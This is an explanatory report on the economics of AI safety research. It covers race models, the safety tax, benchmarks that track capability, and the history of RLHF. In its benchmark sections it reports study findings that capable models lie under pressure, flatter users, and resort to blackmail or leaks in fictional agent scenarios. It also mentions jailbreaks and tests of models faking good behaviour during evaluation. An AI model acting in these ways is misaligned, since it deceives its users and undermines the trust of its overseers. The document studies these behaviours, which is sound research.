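A small improvement that lowers the danger from 10 to 8 per cent does not make firms that weigh the risk any safer, because they use all of it to increase performance. It lowers the risk by 16 points for firms that ignore the risk, since they were already at the boundary and could not trade the improvement for more performance. Firms that weigh the risk become safer only after the danger falls below 7.5 per cent, when they reach the boundary too. Small safety improvements may therefore help most when companies care least about safety, provided that those companies adopt them. This is another reason to value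 cheap fixes that reckless developers will use.

A safety result can also move the boundary. If it has enough spillover to make higher performance feasible, even firms at the boundary will offset some of the safety benefit by raising performance, though probably less than firms far from it.

In the full model, total risk can even rise after a safety improvement. This happens only if the improvement works at every level of performance and the model uses a particular formula to determine who wins. Modeling Cooperation calls this outcome plausible in the model but highly unlikely in practice.

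The two race models give different results because they make different assumptions about danger. In the 2013 model, a team gives up speed to gain safety, and a more capable system is no more dangerous than a weak one. In the tradeoff example, danger grows with performance, so a safer method makes the next increase in performance less risky. A funder can therefore ask whether a result would make developers willing to build something more powerful. A general method for controlling AI might well have that effect, but a repair for one known fault probably wouldn't.

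### How much of the gain is lost

The loss could be anywhere from nothing to everything, and Gan (2026) tries to narrow that range in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. In Gan's model, three labs each choose how much of their computing power to spend on capability research. A lab that finishes earlier is more likely to win a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three.

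In this model, a racing lab accepts another month of delay only if the month lowers cumulative hazard, the total danger added up over time, by at least

N·r + κ(N − 1)π

Here N is the number of labs, r is the monthly discount rate, κ is how strongly an early finish affects who wins, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. With Gan's numbers, the threshold is 8.3 per cent. If one rule bound all the labs, they would accept a month's delay for a reduction of only 0.25 per cent, because none could gain on the others by hurrying.

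The formula is a theorem, but the percentages come from a calibrated scenario. Gan takes the main inputs from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In that example, AI developed at full speed goes from automating programming to outperforming the best human experts in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Gan then chooses κ so that the labs race at that speed.

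Suppose that safety research becomes 25 per cent more productive. If the labs kept their pace, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 63 per cent. Instead they raise the share of computing power that goes to capability research from 50 to 61 per cent, so the chance falls only to 66 per cent. For the larger improvements that Gan tested, racing cancels 26 to 34 per cent of the safety gain. If that is roughly right, a funder should discount the benefit of a general safety method by about a third.

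Nobody has measured this discount in real companies. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) comes closest, using a game. In it, 338 people recruited online played in pairs, each running an imaginary technology company. In every round, a player chose Safe, which moved the company forward by one step, or Unsafe, which moved it by one and a half steps and also paid more. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a one in five chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won a large prize, but the winner could lose everything. The chance of losing everything rose with the proportion of Unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group.

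Risk compensation implies that people should choose Unsafe more often when the maximum risk is 60 per cent than when it is 90 per cent. Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered that comparison and found no significant difference. Players' general appetite for risk, measured in a separate gambling task, didn't predict their choices either.

In the experiment, if a player had just chosen Safe and the two companies were level, an Unsafe move by the rival multiplied the odds that the player would choose Unsafe next by about 1.8. Players who had fallen behind also chose Unsafe more often than players who were ahead. These patterns are weaker evidence than a confirmed prediction, because the researchers looked for them after their main hypotheses had failed, and the effect of position was significant in only some of the analyses. Every player had a rival, so the experiment can't show how people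 would have behaved without one. It also left out the danger that an AI company poses to everybody else, because players endangered only themselves.

The experiment suggests that developers may pay more attention to what their competitors are doing than to how dangerous their own work is. If so, risk compensation would cancel less of a safety method's benefit than the tradeoff model implies, but a careful company that fell behind might start to cut corners.

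### Could safety research put reckless developers ahead?

Some people draw a stronger conclusion, that without regulation, safety research increases the chance of an AI catastrophe, or "P(doom)". The argument has four premises:

1. Labs with more capable AI improve it faster, because they attract more investment and can use better models in their own research.
2. Cautious labs develop AI more slowly than reckless ones, because safety tests take computing power and a failed test can mean retraining a model.
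3. Reckless labs are more likely to cause a catastrophe.
4. Without regulation, cautious labs adopt more of the new safety measures than reckless labs do.

Each new safeguard therefore slows the cautious labs, and the gap between them and the reckless labs then widens by itself. With little safety research, the gap would stay small enough for luck or a single breakthrough to close. Strong research and strong regulation together would slow everyone down. The worst case is strong research with weak regulation, which tends to leave a reckless lab in front.

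Leaders do have the advantages that the first premise describes, but growing computing power counteracts them, because a lab that slows down has more of it when it reaches each later stage. In Gan's scenario, a lab that halves its research share finishes in 22 months instead of 18, which is far less than double the time. This assumes that every lab's computing power grows at the same rate. If investors abandon the slower lab, the gap will be larger.

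The premise that caution costs speed is often true, but not always. Jensen and colleagues represent the safety tax by a number θ in the formula

s = A·Xᵅ·p^(−θ)

where s is safety, X the computing power spent on it, p the system's performance, and A and α describe how productive that spending is. When θ is positive, a more capable system is harder to make safe. When it is negative, performance and safety improve together, which might happen in markets where only safe systems sell. Their example is self-driving cars, which few people would buy if they were either dangerous or incompetent. A lab can also take computing power for safety from its customers, which costs revenue but doesn't slow research directly.

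The claim about reckless labs is almost true by definition, but how reckless a lab is depends partly on its position in the race. In the 2013 model, a leader with a long lead can be careful without being overtaken, and in the experiment, players who fell behind took more risks. A safeguard that makes a careful lab lose its lead may therefore also make that lab less careful, a mechanism the argument's premises leave out.

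The weakest premise is that careful developers will adopt safety research more than reckless ones. It holds for an audit tool that only careful developers act on, but not for an easy fix that everyone wants. Research can also replace a burdensome safeguard with a less burdensome one, which lets a careful lab move faster. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* treats lost usefulness as an important predictor of whether a safety measure is politically feasible, but perhaps not the main one. It also points out that capability research can enlarge a reasonable developer's safety budget, because a developer whose system is already very useful loses less by giving up some of that usefulness.

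Even if all four premises hold, the objection succeeds only if the slowdown does more harm than the safeguard does good. The audit tool in the earlier risk calculation stopped being worthwhile when the careful developer's chance of leading fell by about 5.5 percentage points. In Gan's contest, where a one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5, a delay of about three months would cause a drop of that size. The objection therefore doesn't apply to an audit that takes two weeks, but it may apply to one that regularly leads to months of retraining.

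Gan also calculates what happens if one of the three labs almost stops its capability research. Its rivals slow down too, cutting their research share from 50 to 35 per cent, because each now expects to win more often and has less to gain by hurrying. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 per cent, whereas the P(doom) argument predicts that slowing down would do harm. The reduction is only 27 per cent of what a common rule would achieve. The result assumes that the prize is large, since rivals could respond to a smaller one by speeding up. It also assumes that each lab adds its own share of the danger, so a lab that slows down removes some of it. If only the first lab to finish could cause a catastrophe, slowing down would remove much less.

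### Safety work that leads to a deployment

A company won't sell a household robot that occasionally kills a child. Research that prevents such accidents can therefore bring a product to market, and may put it in the dangerous valley described earlier. The amount of harm that follows depends on how AI systems fail.

If stronger systems fail in similar ways to weaker ones, only more seriously, then work on today's failures makes later systems safer too. The danger is greater if a system behaves well until it passes some threshold, such as being able to tell that it is in a test. In that case, a company that reaches AGI without a major accident because it fixed its weaker systems may wrongly assume that the next system is safe too.

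The amount of work left also matters. If safety is all or nothing, an extra project changes the outcome most when researchers are already close to a solution. When they are far from one, the project adds almost nothing to safety but could still lead somebody to release a system.

This argument applies only to developers who would otherwise have held back. A reckless developer would have released the system anyway, so a fix that it adopts is a gain. The argument also does not count against outside funding for a fix that a company would have made itself to sell its product. It applies most strongly to neglected research that removes a cautious developer's last obstacle to deployment.

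### How the safety tax changes when AI does the research

The race models mostly treat the safety tax as fixed, but AI systems may change it by doing research. *AI safety tax dynamics* (Cotton-Barratt, 2024) argues that the tax rises if AI automates capability research before safety research, and falls if AI automates safety research first. AI could also help companies and governments reach agreements, which would make a high tax easier to accept.

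Cotton-Barratt expects the tax to be low for the first AGI, because systems about as clever as people have few ways to cause an existential catastrophe. They would struggle to build their own power base or run a large enough secret research laboratory. The tax should also be fairly low for very advanced superintelligence, because by then researchers, many of them AI systems, will probably have worked out how to build minds that are safe by design.

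The peak comes in between, when AI is mildly to moderately superintelligent. Automation is likely to be most uneven across fields in that period. Capability research may take off first, because it is easier to measure and needs less philosophical judgement than safety research.

Cotton-Barratt isn't very confident in this picture, and one reader doubted that the tax would fall again. The reader thought that even a superintelligence that did what its developers intended would have only a 30 to 40 per cent chance of being philosophically competent without special effort. Cotton-Barratt replied that safety requires only the weaker skill of reasoning well about factual questions whose answers nobody can test yet, and that developers could train this skill on questions whose answers they already know.

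If the peak comes later, a method that halves the tax on present systems may be worth less than one that still works on systems that do research. Cotton-Barratt also recommends more political work now, so that developers can agree to accept a high tax when the peak arrives.

### Questions to ask about adoption

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) compares taking computing power for safety from a lab's customers with taking it from its capability research. It models another calibrated scenario, with an 18-month takeoff and a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. The lab starts with 50 per cent of its computing power in capability research, 5 per cent in safety and 45 per cent serving customers. If customers give up 11.5 per cent of the value of the services they would have received in those 18 months, the safety share can rise to almost 15 per cent without delaying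 progress. The chance of catastrophe then falls to 58 per cent, or to 51 per cent if the lab does most of the extra safety work early.

When capability research already uses most of a developer's computing power, the developer loses less by taking from research than from customers. In the scenario, this holds once research's share passes 64 per cent. Anthropic's accounts for the first half of 2026 show that at least 73 per cent of its spending on computing went to uses other than serving paying customers. That suggests it should take computing power from research, although the figure also includes free users and internal use.

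In this model, safety work slows a developer less when it also advances capability, an effect called spillover. In one setting, each unit of computing power used for safety advances capability as much as 0.2 units of capability research. Moving one point from research to safety then reduces effective research by only about 0.8 points, so the delay is shorter. If the computing power comes from customers instead, progress speeds up slightly and they get better models sooner, which makes up for part of their loss. With the safety share fixed at 14.5 per cent, AI reaches the final milestone about six days earlier, and the chance of catastrophe is 58.7 per cent instead of 58.1.

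A regulator who knew about the spillover could require more safety work at the same cost to customers and bring the chance down to about 53 per cent. In this scenario, failing to spend the saving on safety does far more harm than the spillover. But the model has only one lab, under a regulator's control, and a lab in a race could use the saving to go faster instead.

A funder who offers to cover a careful lab's safety costs should also check how careful the lab is. Jensen and colleagues solved their model numerically for many cases and found that subsidising computing power usually makes the world safer if the developer is much more careful than its competitors. If the developer is only somewhat more careful, the subsidy often makes the world less safe, because the developer puts part of it into performance.

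It may be hard to tell whether a lab is keeping a commitment to safety research. In 2023, OpenAI promised 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then to research on aligning superintelligence. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) cites a press report that OpenAI didn't keep the promise. OpenAI disbanded the team working on this research in 2024. Even a lab willing to comply may not know how much computing power it uses for safety. According to Gan, Anthropic's estimate that safety takes about 6 per cent of its research computing rests on best-effort labels for a single week.

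Even imperfect detection can deter teams from ignoring safety. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) models a race in which teams divide the market in proportion to their speed, but customers abandon a team if they find out that it ignored safety. Suppose that two teams would each get half the market by being safe, and that ignoring safety makes a team 50 per cent faster. If one team cheats undetected, its share rises to 60 per cent, so cheating lowers its expected share once the chance of discovery exceeds one in six. This deterrent works only if customers care about the kind of safety being ignored. They may well abandon a company whose product harms them but stay with one whose research endangers people in general.

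Six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026, committing to internal controls and outside audits. The accord has no penalties and no limit on speed. Gan concludes that it may lower risk by improving safety work but won't slow the race, because each lab still gains as much as before by going faster.

One alternative is to make winning less valuable through a windfall clause, in which companies promise to give away part of any extremely large profits from AI. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds such a promise to the 2013 race model, where it lowers enmity. If both teams in the earlier example promise half of the prize to causes they value as highly as their own profits, enmity falls by half, and the chance of disaster when capabilities are public falls from 67 to 42 per cent.

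The promise takes effect only if every competitor signs, so no company is bound while a rival is free. A company that declines therefore keeps the whole prize if it wins, but it also leaves everyone in the more dangerous race. Bova and colleagues find that companies often do better by joining, and have most reason to join when the race is most dangerous. Enforcement remains a weakness, because the winner might become powerful enough to break its promise.

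## How to test whether a safety gain is more than a capability gain

The estimates so far depend on knowing a project's safety gain and its capability spillover. Researchers can measure both, at least roughly, with benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. A safety benchmark might measure how often a model refuses to help with a crime, while a capability benchmark might measure how many maths problems it solves.

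More capable models often score higher on both safety and capability benchmarks. A company can therefore train a larger model, see its score rise on a test of truthfulness, and present the result as progress on safety. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to find the benchmarks that make this possible.

### Correlating a safety benchmark with capability

The method needs a set of models of widely varying ability. It has four steps:

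1. Run every model on several capability benchmarks, and rescale the scores on each benchmark to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.
2. Find the first principal component, which is the weighted combination of these benchmarks on which the models differ most. A model's value on it is its capability score. (If the software returns a component on which better models score lower, reverse the sign.)
3. Run the same models on the safety benchmark, and reverse its scores if necessary so that higher means safer.
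4. Rank the models by capability and by safety, and compute the Spearman correlation between the two rankings.

If no models tie, the Spearman correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6·Σd²/(n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Written as a percentage, 100 means that the rankings are identical, 0 that they are unrelated, and −100 that one is the reverse of the other.

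Here is a made-up example with six models. Jailbreaks are prompts designed to get round a model's safety training.

| Model | Knowledge | Maths | Capability score | Avoiding myths | Resisting jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 20 | −2.09 | 35 | 60 |
| B | 50 | 45 | −0.72 | 42 | 80 |
| C | 60 | 30 | −0.88 | 48 | 45 |
| D | 70 | 60 | 0.69 | 55 | 75 |
| E | 80 | 55 | 0.91 | 70 | 50 |
| F | 90 | 75 | 2.09 | 66 | 65 |

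With only two capability tests, the component gives them equal weight, so the capability score is the sum of the two rescaled scores divided by √2. It captures 94 per cent of the variance. For the myths test, Σd² is 4 and the correlation is 89 per cent, so the test ranks the models almost as the capability tests do. For the jailbreak test, Σd² is 28 and the correlation is 20 per cent, but it would have been 49 per cent if model F had scored 85 instead of 65. This example only illustrates the arithmetic, because six models are far too few to judge a benchmark.

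Ren and colleagues used 26 chat models and, in a separate analysis, 27 base models, which have not been trained to act as assistants. They built the capability score from 12 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. The first principal component of the benchmark scores captured 70.8 per cent of the variance among chat models and 78.3 per cent among base models. As a check, they correlated the safety scores with the computing power used in training and mostly got similar results. The effective sample of chat models is smaller than 26, because eight belong to one family, Qwen 1.5, and related models tend to behave alike.

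The paper calls a correlation below 40 per cent low. For comparison, scores on the mathematics sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance exams, have a correlation of 81.5 per cent, and the capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5 per cent on average. The 40 per cent threshold is a judgement, though it is about two standard deviations below the benchmarks' average.

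### Which benchmarks track capability

The table gives a selection of the results for chat models.

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answers questions about long texts | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that another model, standing in for people, rates highly | 78.7% |
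| GPQA | Answers graduate-level science questions | 77.7% |
| Chatbot Arena | Wins votes from people comparing two anonymous models | 62.1% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats demographic groups alike when making decisions | 33.2% |
| RuLES Red Team | Keeps to rules when a user tries to trick it | 16.1% |
| Human Jailbreaks | Resists jailbreaks written by people | −31.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Seeks less power in text adventure games | −46.1% |
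| Sycophancy | Does not simply repeat the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biology | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

About half of the safety benchmarks in the study closely tracked capability. MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena, both common measures of alignment with human preferences, were well above the 40 per cent line. A company can raise its score on either by building a more capable model, because people prefer capable assistants.

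A negative correlation means that more capable models did worse. This result is almost guaranteed for WMDP, because the benchmark is a knowledge test with the score reversed. The sycophancy correlation is more informative, because the test's design doesn't guarantee that more capable models will flatter users more.

A benchmark's subject is a poor guide to how closely its scores correlate with capability. Researchers class both ANLI, a set of language questions written to fool older models, and jailbreak tests as measures of robustness to attack. ANLI scores had an 81.5 per cent correlation with capability, while the correlations for jailbreak tests were negative. Ren and colleagues suggest that tests of moral knowledge may track capability more than tests of behaviour do, but they advise measuring each benchmark's correlation instead of relying on that distinction.

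### Comparing a method with its untreated baseline

A correlation across models describes a benchmark, but a funder usually wants to judge a method, such as a new kind of training. It is better to do that by comparing the same model with and without the method. In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) recommend measuring how much the method improves the safety metric and how much it changes scores on typical measures of general capability. A method that raises only the safety score clearly improves the balance between safety and capability, but the effect on overall risk is less clear if it raises both. Hendrycks and Mazeika suggest that more cautious researchers aim for almost no effect on capability.

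One example is anomaly detection, in which an image classifier must flag pictures unlike those it was trained on. Among ordinary classifiers, the more accurate ones detect anomalies better, so a researcher could improve detection just by building a better classifier. But some methods raise detection well above what a classifier's accuracy would predict, without making the classifier much more accurate.

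The same idea works for language models. Suppose that, among untreated models, each extra point of capability goes with one extra point of safety. A method that adds six points to both makes a model no safer than an untreated model of the same capability. A method that adds six points of safety and two of capability beats the trend by four points. Researchers still need to report both changes, because a method that lowered capability by ten points and left safety unchanged would also beat the trend by ten points.

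A fair comparison also needs a control, another copy of the model that gets the same amount of ordinary training. Without one, a researcher can't tell whether the method or the extra training changed the scores.

This design measures the safety tax as well as spillover. *Safety Tax* (2025) compares reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before answering, before and after safety training. One kind of training, DirectRefusal, made the models less harmful but cut their accuracy on reasoning problems by about 15 percentage points. Another, SafeChain, reduced accuracy less but also restored less safety.

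*Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) reports a better tradeoff between safety and reasoning. Its method, PreSafe, trains a model to decide whether a request is safe before it starts to reason. In a seven-billion-parameter model, PreSafe made answers substantially safer while reasoning scores stayed close to the baseline. SafeChain also left this model's reasoning scores roughly unchanged, although it had clearly lowered reasoning scores in the earlier study. The loss in reasoning ability therefore depends on the model as well as the method, so a funder should ask for results on more than one model.

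Ren and colleagues doubt that a convention of holding the model constant will last. Researchers who studied how well image classifiers handle blurred or noisy pictures once proposed measures that adjusted for a model's general accuracy, but later work moved away from them. Once a benchmark becomes popular, people will raise their scores in whatever way is easiest. Ren and colleagues therefore prefer benchmarks designed to exclude capability. That is good advice for benchmark designers, but a funder can enforce the convention in its own grants by requiring the baseline results.

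### Narrowing truthfulness to its safety part

Truthfulness is a mixed goal, and Hendrycks and Mazeika divide it into three parts:

- Accuracy means that what the model believes is true.
- Calibration means that its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, it is right 70 per cent of the time when it is 70 per cent sure.
- Honesty means that it says what it believes.

Improving accuracy is ordinary capability research. They advise researchers who want a clear safety benefit to work on calibration or honesty instead.

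For calibration, the result depends on the formula. The Brier score is the average squared difference between a model's confidence and what turns out to be true, so lower is better. For a model that always states confidence c and is right a fraction a of the time, it equals

(a − c)² + a(1 − a)

The first term of the Brier score is the calibration error squared, and the second depends only on accuracy. Suppose one model is right 90 per cent of the time but always says it is 80 per cent sure. Its Brier score is 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.10. Another model is right 60 per cent of the time and always says it is 60 per cent sure, so its score is 0 + 0.24 = 0.24. The second model is perfectly calibrated but has the worse score.

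Ren and colleagues found that ranking chat models by Brier score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, gave nearly the same order as ranking them by accuracy, with a correlation of 95.5 per cent. Root mean squared calibration error, which leaves out the accuracy term, had a 20.1 per cent correlation with accuracy. It doesn't always separate calibration from accuracy this well, since the correlation rose to 47.9 per cent on PIQA, a test of physical common sense. The Brier score can still be useful for comparing calibration methods on one model.

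To measure honesty, a researcher has to know what a model believes. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) treats a belief as the answer a model gives consistently when nothing encourages it to lie. It asks the model about a fact several times in neutral terms, and separately gives it a task that creates a reason to misstate that fact, such as writing a press statement for an organisation that the truth would embarrass. A statement that contradicts the model's belief counts as a lie, while a mistaken belief counts only against accuracy.

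Across 27 models tested with MASK, those trained with more compute tended to be more accurate but less honest, with correlations of 87.3 per cent for accuracy and −59.9 per cent for honesty. Among the leading models of the time, the share of lies ranged from 27 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63 per cent for Grok 2. However, the honesty score is the share of cases without a lie, so a model that always evaded the question would get a perfect score. A weak model with few consistent beliefs also has fewer chances to lie, which may explain part of the negative correlation. A funder using MASK should therefore look at how often a model evades as well as how often it lies.

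### Whether the correlations hold for newer models

The largest replication, *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026), supports the main finding. The researchers ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and analysed the 48 benchmarks that gave usable rankings. Tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more closely related to capability tests than to other tests of the same kind. For privacy and unsafe behaviour, the relation with capability was strongly negative. The findings held for models released before October 2024 and for later ones.

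BBQ, a popular test of bias, behaved more like a test of reasoning when scored by accuracy. For example, a model might be told that Maria and John often go to the gym together, then asked who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model may answer "John", but so may a model that reasons badly. According to Desai and colleagues, accuracy on BBQ is often the only bias score that companies report for a new model.

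They also found that a shared answer format predicted the similarity of two benchmarks about twice as strongly as a shared subject. A multiple-choice safety test may therefore correlate with multiple-choice capability tests partly because of its format. The 2024 data also suggest this. TruthfulQA's correlation with capability was 81.2 per cent when chat models chose answers from a list, but 32.8 per cent when they wrote their own answers and a grader checked only whether these were true. It rose to 72.9 per cent when the written answers also had to be informative.

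The results are less settled for agents, which carry out tasks using software tools. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, tested up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025 on four agent-safety benchmarks. In one of them, R-Judge, a model judges whether a record of an agent's actions is unsafe. Scores that gave equal weight to recognising safe and unsafe records had a 71 per cent correlation with MMLU, but the correlation was only 16 per cent when the same answers were scored solely on how many safe records the model recognised.

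More capable models were better at completing tasks, with a correlation of 60 per cent, but they were also more likely to resort to blackmail or leaks in fictional scenarios. The correlation between capability and avoiding such behaviour was −44 per cent, though it shrank to −16 per cent, with a wide margin of error, in an expanded sample of 40 models. Resistance to jailbreaks correlated negatively with capability in 2024 but positively in the later tests, at 8 per cent among the first 21 models and 34 per cent among 41. The 2024 tests used different jailbreaks, so this may not be a real change over time.

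Wang and colleagues also warn about small samples. With seven models, two of their safety scores seemed to trade off against each other, with a correlation of −64 per cent, but with 18 models the correlation was 2 per cent. When they drew seven models at random from the 18, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 50 per cent, positive or negative.

Smaller comparisons reach different answers depending on the kind of safety:

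- *DeepSight* (2026) found that reasoning models averaged 11.6 per cent on a test of safety from manipulation, against about 30 per cent for other models. All three reasoning models it examined did well on a test of whether they faked good behaviour during evaluation.
- *LPS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents that operate a computer, found that more capable models were generally safer. It left out tasks that the agent failed to carry out.
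- *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026) tested 15 models on applying human rights to people's lives. Moving from Claude Sonnet 4.6 to Claude Opus 4.8 added 0.71 points of capability but slightly lowered the score for avoiding harm.

As in 2024, many safety tests largely track capability, and several important behaviours do not improve with it. The individual percentages from that year are much less reliable than this overall pattern. Anyone who relies on one should recompute it with current models, preferably at least 20 from several developers, and with more than one scoring method.

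### What neither test can show

A low correlation with capability doesn't make a benchmark good, since random scores would also have a correlation near zero. On one common way of scoring R-Judge, a program that always answered "unsafe" would beat five of the 21 models that Wang and colleagues tested. Popularity is also weak evidence of quality. *Benchmark of Benchmarks* (Chu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) examined 31 safety benchmarks and found that only 39 per cent of the code repositories ran without changes. Benchmarks received more citations when they had prominent authors and code that was ready to run, but not when the code was better written.

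A high correlation doesn't make a method useless either. GPQA was designed partly for experiments in scalable oversight, meaning methods for judging AI work that people cannot reliably judge unaided. Such an experiment might measure how much a method helps non-experts recognise correct answers, which a model's own score on the questions doesn't show. Ren and colleagues conclude that many oversight methods are repackaged capability work, but the correlation shows only that a higher GPQA score is no evidence of better oversight.

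They also argue that if a safety property improves with capability, future models will probably have it anyway, so researchers should work on problems that persist. This is a reasonable default, but it assumes that the improvement will be large enough and come soon enough, and that capability causes it. Companies with more capable models may instead do more safety training. That cannot be the whole explanation, because TruthfulQA and MT-Bench scores also correlated with capability among base models, at 69.7 and 64.2 per cent.

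Neither test predicts who will adopt a result, so neither could distinguish the audit tool from the cheap fix in the earlier risk calculation. A large safety tax, however, suggests that reckless developers will refuse a method, even if it scores well on the safety benchmark.

Scores also don't measure what other researchers learn from a project. Hendrycks and Mazeika discuss adversarial training, which makes image classifiers harder to fool by training them on deliberately altered pictures. The classifiers became less accurate on ordinary pictures and took more computation to train, so a baseline comparison would have shown no spillover. But other researchers later used adversarial training to improve language models. In a project on moral behaviour in text games, researchers modified a widely used software library to make a language model run faster, which helped capability research a little.

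Hendrycks and Mazeika provide a questionnaire that asks researchers to describe a way their own work could speed up capabilities. A funder can put the same question to an applicant, and to someone who works on capabilities and would know how to use the result.

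## Training models on human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-documented case of capability spillover. Safety researchers developed it to teach AI systems what people want, and it became the step that turns a language model into a useful assistant. Almost everyone agrees that this made AI more profitable, but people disagree about how much it sped up the development of dangerous systems and whether the safety benefits were worth it.

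### Why safety researchers wanted it

In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to get a high score, called the reward. For many tasks, nobody knows how to write the rule that sets the score. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind (2017) gave the example of a robot that scrambles an egg. A simple rule based on the robot's sensors would often reward behaviour that leaves the egg unscrambled. They linked this difficulty to the concern that AI systems might pursue objectives that conflict with human values.

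"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" replaced the hand-written reward function with human judgement. A person watched two clips of the system's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and chose the better one. A second neural network, the reward model, learned to predict these choices, and the system trained on the reward model's scores, so people had to give feedback on less than 1 per cent of the system's interactions. About an hour of human feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

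Christiano saw RLHF as a first step. He expected problems once people could no longer judge the consequences of an AI system's actions, and he wanted to work on solving them. But most machine-learning researchers he spoke to before 2017 thought training on expensive human judgements was impractical, so they had little interest in how it might fail later. A trial with language models in 2017 did not look promising enough to continue. Geoffrey Irving then started a larger team at OpenAI, which finished its first RLHF project on language models in 2019.

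### How it works on a language model

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the method to GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI had trained to predict the next piece of text on web pages. GPT-3 often continued a request instead of carrying it out. Asked in French for a story about a time-travelling frog, it produced a list of further writing assignments. OpenAI called the retrained version InstructGPT and made it in three steps:

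1. Demonstrations. Contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. This is supervised training, and it used about 13,000 prompts.
2. Comparisons. Contractors ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt, and a reward model learned to predict the rankings. This used about 33,000 prompts.
3. Policy training. The model answered about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm made high-scoring answers more likely.

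In the second step, the reward model gives each answer a score r. The predicted chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

1/(1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

If the scores are equal, A has a 50 per cent chance of being chosen. The chance rises to 73 per cent if A scores one point more, and to 88 per cent if it scores two points more. Chess Elo ratings work in a similar way. Training adjusts the scores to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible.

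The third step maximises the average of

r(x, y) − β·log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x))

Here x is the prompt, y is the answer, π is the probability that the model now gives that answer, and π₀ is the probability after the first step. The second term penalizes drifting from the earlier model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is included because the reward model makes mistakes, and a model trained hard to score well will find answers that the reward model overrates. At the optimum, if one answer scores 2.3β more than another, the ratio of its probability to the other's is ten times what it was in the earlier model.

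### The InstructGPT results

Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT models with 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network. They hired about 40 contractors and tested the models on requests from customers whose data they had not used in training. The contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT to the original GPT-3 of the same size 85 per cent of the time. They still preferred it 71 per cent of the time when GPT-3 got a prompt with examples to help it follow instructions.

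Human raters also preferred the answers of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. The smaller model was better at doing what people asked, though not necessarily more knowledgeable. This skill matters a great deal in open-ended writing and brainstorming, which made up more than half of the requests. Contractors who had produced none of the training data had similar preferences, so the result did not come only from fitting the model to its trainers.

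The safety results were more mixed. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, such as summaries, InstructGPT made things up 21 per cent of the time, compared with 41 per cent for GPT-3. It produced about 25 per cent less toxic text than GPT-3 when instructed to be respectful, but not otherwise. It was no less biased. When instructed to produce toxic text, InstructGPT was much more toxic than GPT-3, because the contractors had put helpfulness first during training.

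The method also needed little computing power. The first and third steps for the largest model took about 65 petaflop/s-days (a petaflop/s-day is a day's work at a million billion operations per second), while the original training of GPT-3 took 3,640. With less than 2 per cent of that computing power, Ouyang and colleagues got a bigger gain in helpfulness than a hundredfold increase in size gave. They concluded that, for their customers' requests, aligning existing models was a more cost-effective investment than training larger ones. They welcomed the low safety tax, because developers might not adopt a method that made their models worse. But a reckless developer would also find this method attractive.

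### The dispute over ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, after training it in much the same way as InstructGPT. The bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users by January. That winter Christiano publicly defended his work on RLHF, and Oliver Habryka, who leads the team behind the forum LessWrong, challenged the defence.

Christiano argued that harder alignment work depended on RLHF. Proposals such as debate also train models on expensive judgements, so researchers needed to get the simple method working before they could test more complicated ones. Researchers would also struggle to interest people in speculative flaws of RLHF if nobody had built an RLHF system, and models trained this way provide realistic examples of systems that mislead their overseers. He conceded that the follow-up work had mostly disappointed. Debate needed models about a hundred times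 larger than he had expected, so researchers could have done other work while they waited for somebody else to develop RLHF.

He was also sure somebody else would have developed it. John Schulman's team at OpenAI, which he believed had built ChatGPT, would have done this "or something else equally good". He thought supervised training on good conversations would have had almost the same effect. In his view, people were impressed because ChatGPT was free, easy to use and designed for conversation, and because they hadn't noticed how much language models had improved since GPT-3. If they had found out later, investment might have jumped more abruptly. He guessed that his own work on RLHF and early language models from 2017 to 2020 had brought powerful AI closer by a few days.

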